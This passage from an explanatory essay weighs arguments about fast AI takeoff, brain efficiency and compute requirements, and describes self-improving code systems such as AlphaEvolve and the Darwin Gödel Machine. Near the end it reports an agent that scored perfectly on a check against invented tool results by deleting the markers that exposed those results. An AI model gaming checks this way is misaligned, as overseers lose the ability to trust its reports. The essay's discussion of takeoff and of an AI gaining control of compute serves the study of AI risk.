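rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve AI. Forecasters who expect automated AI research to cause an explosion think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI labour will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be very low once somebody has the right method, so a small human team could cause a sudden takeoff without AI's help. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of that takeoff. He therefore revives the older picture of a fast, small-scale takeoff, but with almost no need for self-rewriting.

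One commenter on the essay disagrees with him, arguing that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took many years of research. In the commenter's view, the first brain-like systems would probably be inefficient and run on large clusters, and developers could make them useful sooner by combining them with language models. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before a gaming chip is enough to train a superintelligence.

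The commenter also uses AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much extra compute it takes to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. The distance is about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability at Go. AlphaGo Zero gained roughly two to four standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would have needed about 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, the commenter expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate the same climb takes

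10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much compute. Even 38,000 gaming chips would be a small fraction of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. So the objection counts more against a takeoff by a small team than against a fast one. Data centres built for language models could serve as the hardware overhang of the older picture.

Byrnes has since answered the point about years of development in a July 2026 addition to his essay. He cites *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models is partly misleading. He thinks the real gains came from features that brain-like AI would not share, especially heavy use of data and compute.

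Nobody knows when a new method might appear. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, uses a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If a method has led the field for T years, the chance that a successor arrives within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, it gives the same chance within about five years. The essay predicts that a new method will take over where language models stop improving and keep improving at about the same pace. The rule uses almost no information about AI, so it cannot support a precise forecast, but it shows that needing a new method is a poor reason to expect a long delay. Byrnes himself guesses 5 to 25 years.

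Byrnes expects people to discover the method, using language models as ordinary research tools. Chan and colleagues instead include new kinds of AI among the advances that could drive a software explosion. If AI systems found the method, automated research would come first and might lead to something closer to seed AI.

### Is the brain already efficient?

Yudkowsky and Byrnes think software could be much better. Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do its quick thinking in about 100 consecutive steps, while a chip can do a billion in the same time. He also says the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires.

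Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on deep learning and graphics chips, disagreed in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023). He argued that the brain is already close to the best that conventional hardware can do, and that it also learns efficiently. If so, an AI that rewrote its own code would find little to improve.

Much of the dispute that followed was about energy. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

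E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell had estimated that the kind of multiplication a synapse performs needs about 6,000. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replied that a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers for less than 2 × 8 × 0.02, or 0.32, electronvolts. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy stored in each bit, and agreed that he should have been more careful to say so. His limit therefore depends on which machines engineers can build, and physics alone does not impose it.

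Energy efficiency is also a poor guide to how intelligent an AI could become. Several commenters pointed out that an AI can use a building full of chips, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. A jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it is faster and carries passengers. Better software can also get more intelligence out of the same operations without making the hardware more efficient. Cannell accepts that AI can far surpass humans, and he calls his case about software "softer and less quantitative".

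In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues that a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, because evolution tried out brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions, which researchers have since rediscovered as neural networks. He draws a comparison with video games, where programmers took only a few years to get nearly everything possible out of each new generation of hardware.

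But an efficient brain also supports part of Byrnes's argument. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens' worth of experience in 32 years and that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as much. If the brain can learn so well from that little data, there must be a method that needs far less data than today's models do. Cannell doesn't expect that method to need much less compute, though. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

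The compute needed to train a human-level AI largely determines how fast an AI could improve itself. Cannell assumed that each round of self-improvement needs a new training run with ten times the compute of the last. He estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips in 2023, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If training a human-level system takes 10^26 FLOP, training the next level would take all those chips ten days. If it takes 10^24, they could train the next two levels in just over a day. At Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22, they could train 5,000 human-level systems in a day.

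Cannell thought an AI was unlikely to gain control of so many chips, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had more computing power than he had assumed for the whole world. His argument still rules out a takeoff in minutes if each round needs a large training run. It is much weaker against a takeoff that takes weeks, and it hardly applies if Byrnes is right about compute.

### Programs that edit code in a loop

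Some AI systems already rewrite programs, test the results and build on the best ones. To use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores it. Gemini language models generate edits. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, stores the good ones and includes some of them in later prompts to the models.

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The kernel therefore probably took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. At Tadepalli's figure for the average rate of progress, software efficiency rises by 1 per cent about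 every four days. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that they take months to feed back into AlphaEvolve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, comes closer to seed AI because the program it edits is its own. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version replaces proof with testing:

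1. It picks a coding agent from an archive, usually one with a high score or few descendants.
2. That agent studies records of tasks it failed, proposes a change to itself and edits its own Python code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on a multi-language programming test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began writing several solutions and choosing the best. When the researchers let only the original agent make the edits, the results were worse. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement, because agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents.

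One run of the system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. All the agents used the same language model, whose weights never changed, so the loop improved how they used their intelligence but left most of that intelligence unchanged. In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the invented results.

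More recent work has begun to change what these systems left fixed. TTT-Discover (2026) updates the weights of an open language model by continuing to train it on the one problem it is trying to solve, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. People have also used language models to improve the training program in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that published reports favour successes.

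| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI, as Yudkowsky imagined it | In the end, all of the AI's source code | Nothing in principle |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program that a person supplies | Gemini's weights and the scoring test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working | The model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing agents |
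| TTT-Discover | The solution to one problem, and the model's weights while it works on it | The training method and the scoring test |

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel belongs to the first two of Yudkowsky's four stages of self-understanding, in which an AI speeds up code or swaps one method for another. The Darwin Gödel Machine reaches part of the third, since it connects its failures to particular pieces of code and tests new code. Neither system understands how its weights produce its intelligence, which the fourth stage requires. Both find improvements by trial and error, so they need experiments.

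A cheap learning method would bring agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine much closer to seed AI. If training a human-level AI cost $45,000, such an agent could rewrite the learning algorithm itself and test the result for about twice what the Darwin Gödel Machine spent on 80 rounds of improving its tools. A large company could afford thousands of these trials. Nobody has found such a method, so the belief that self-rewriting AI was only postponed still rests mainly on the example of the brain.
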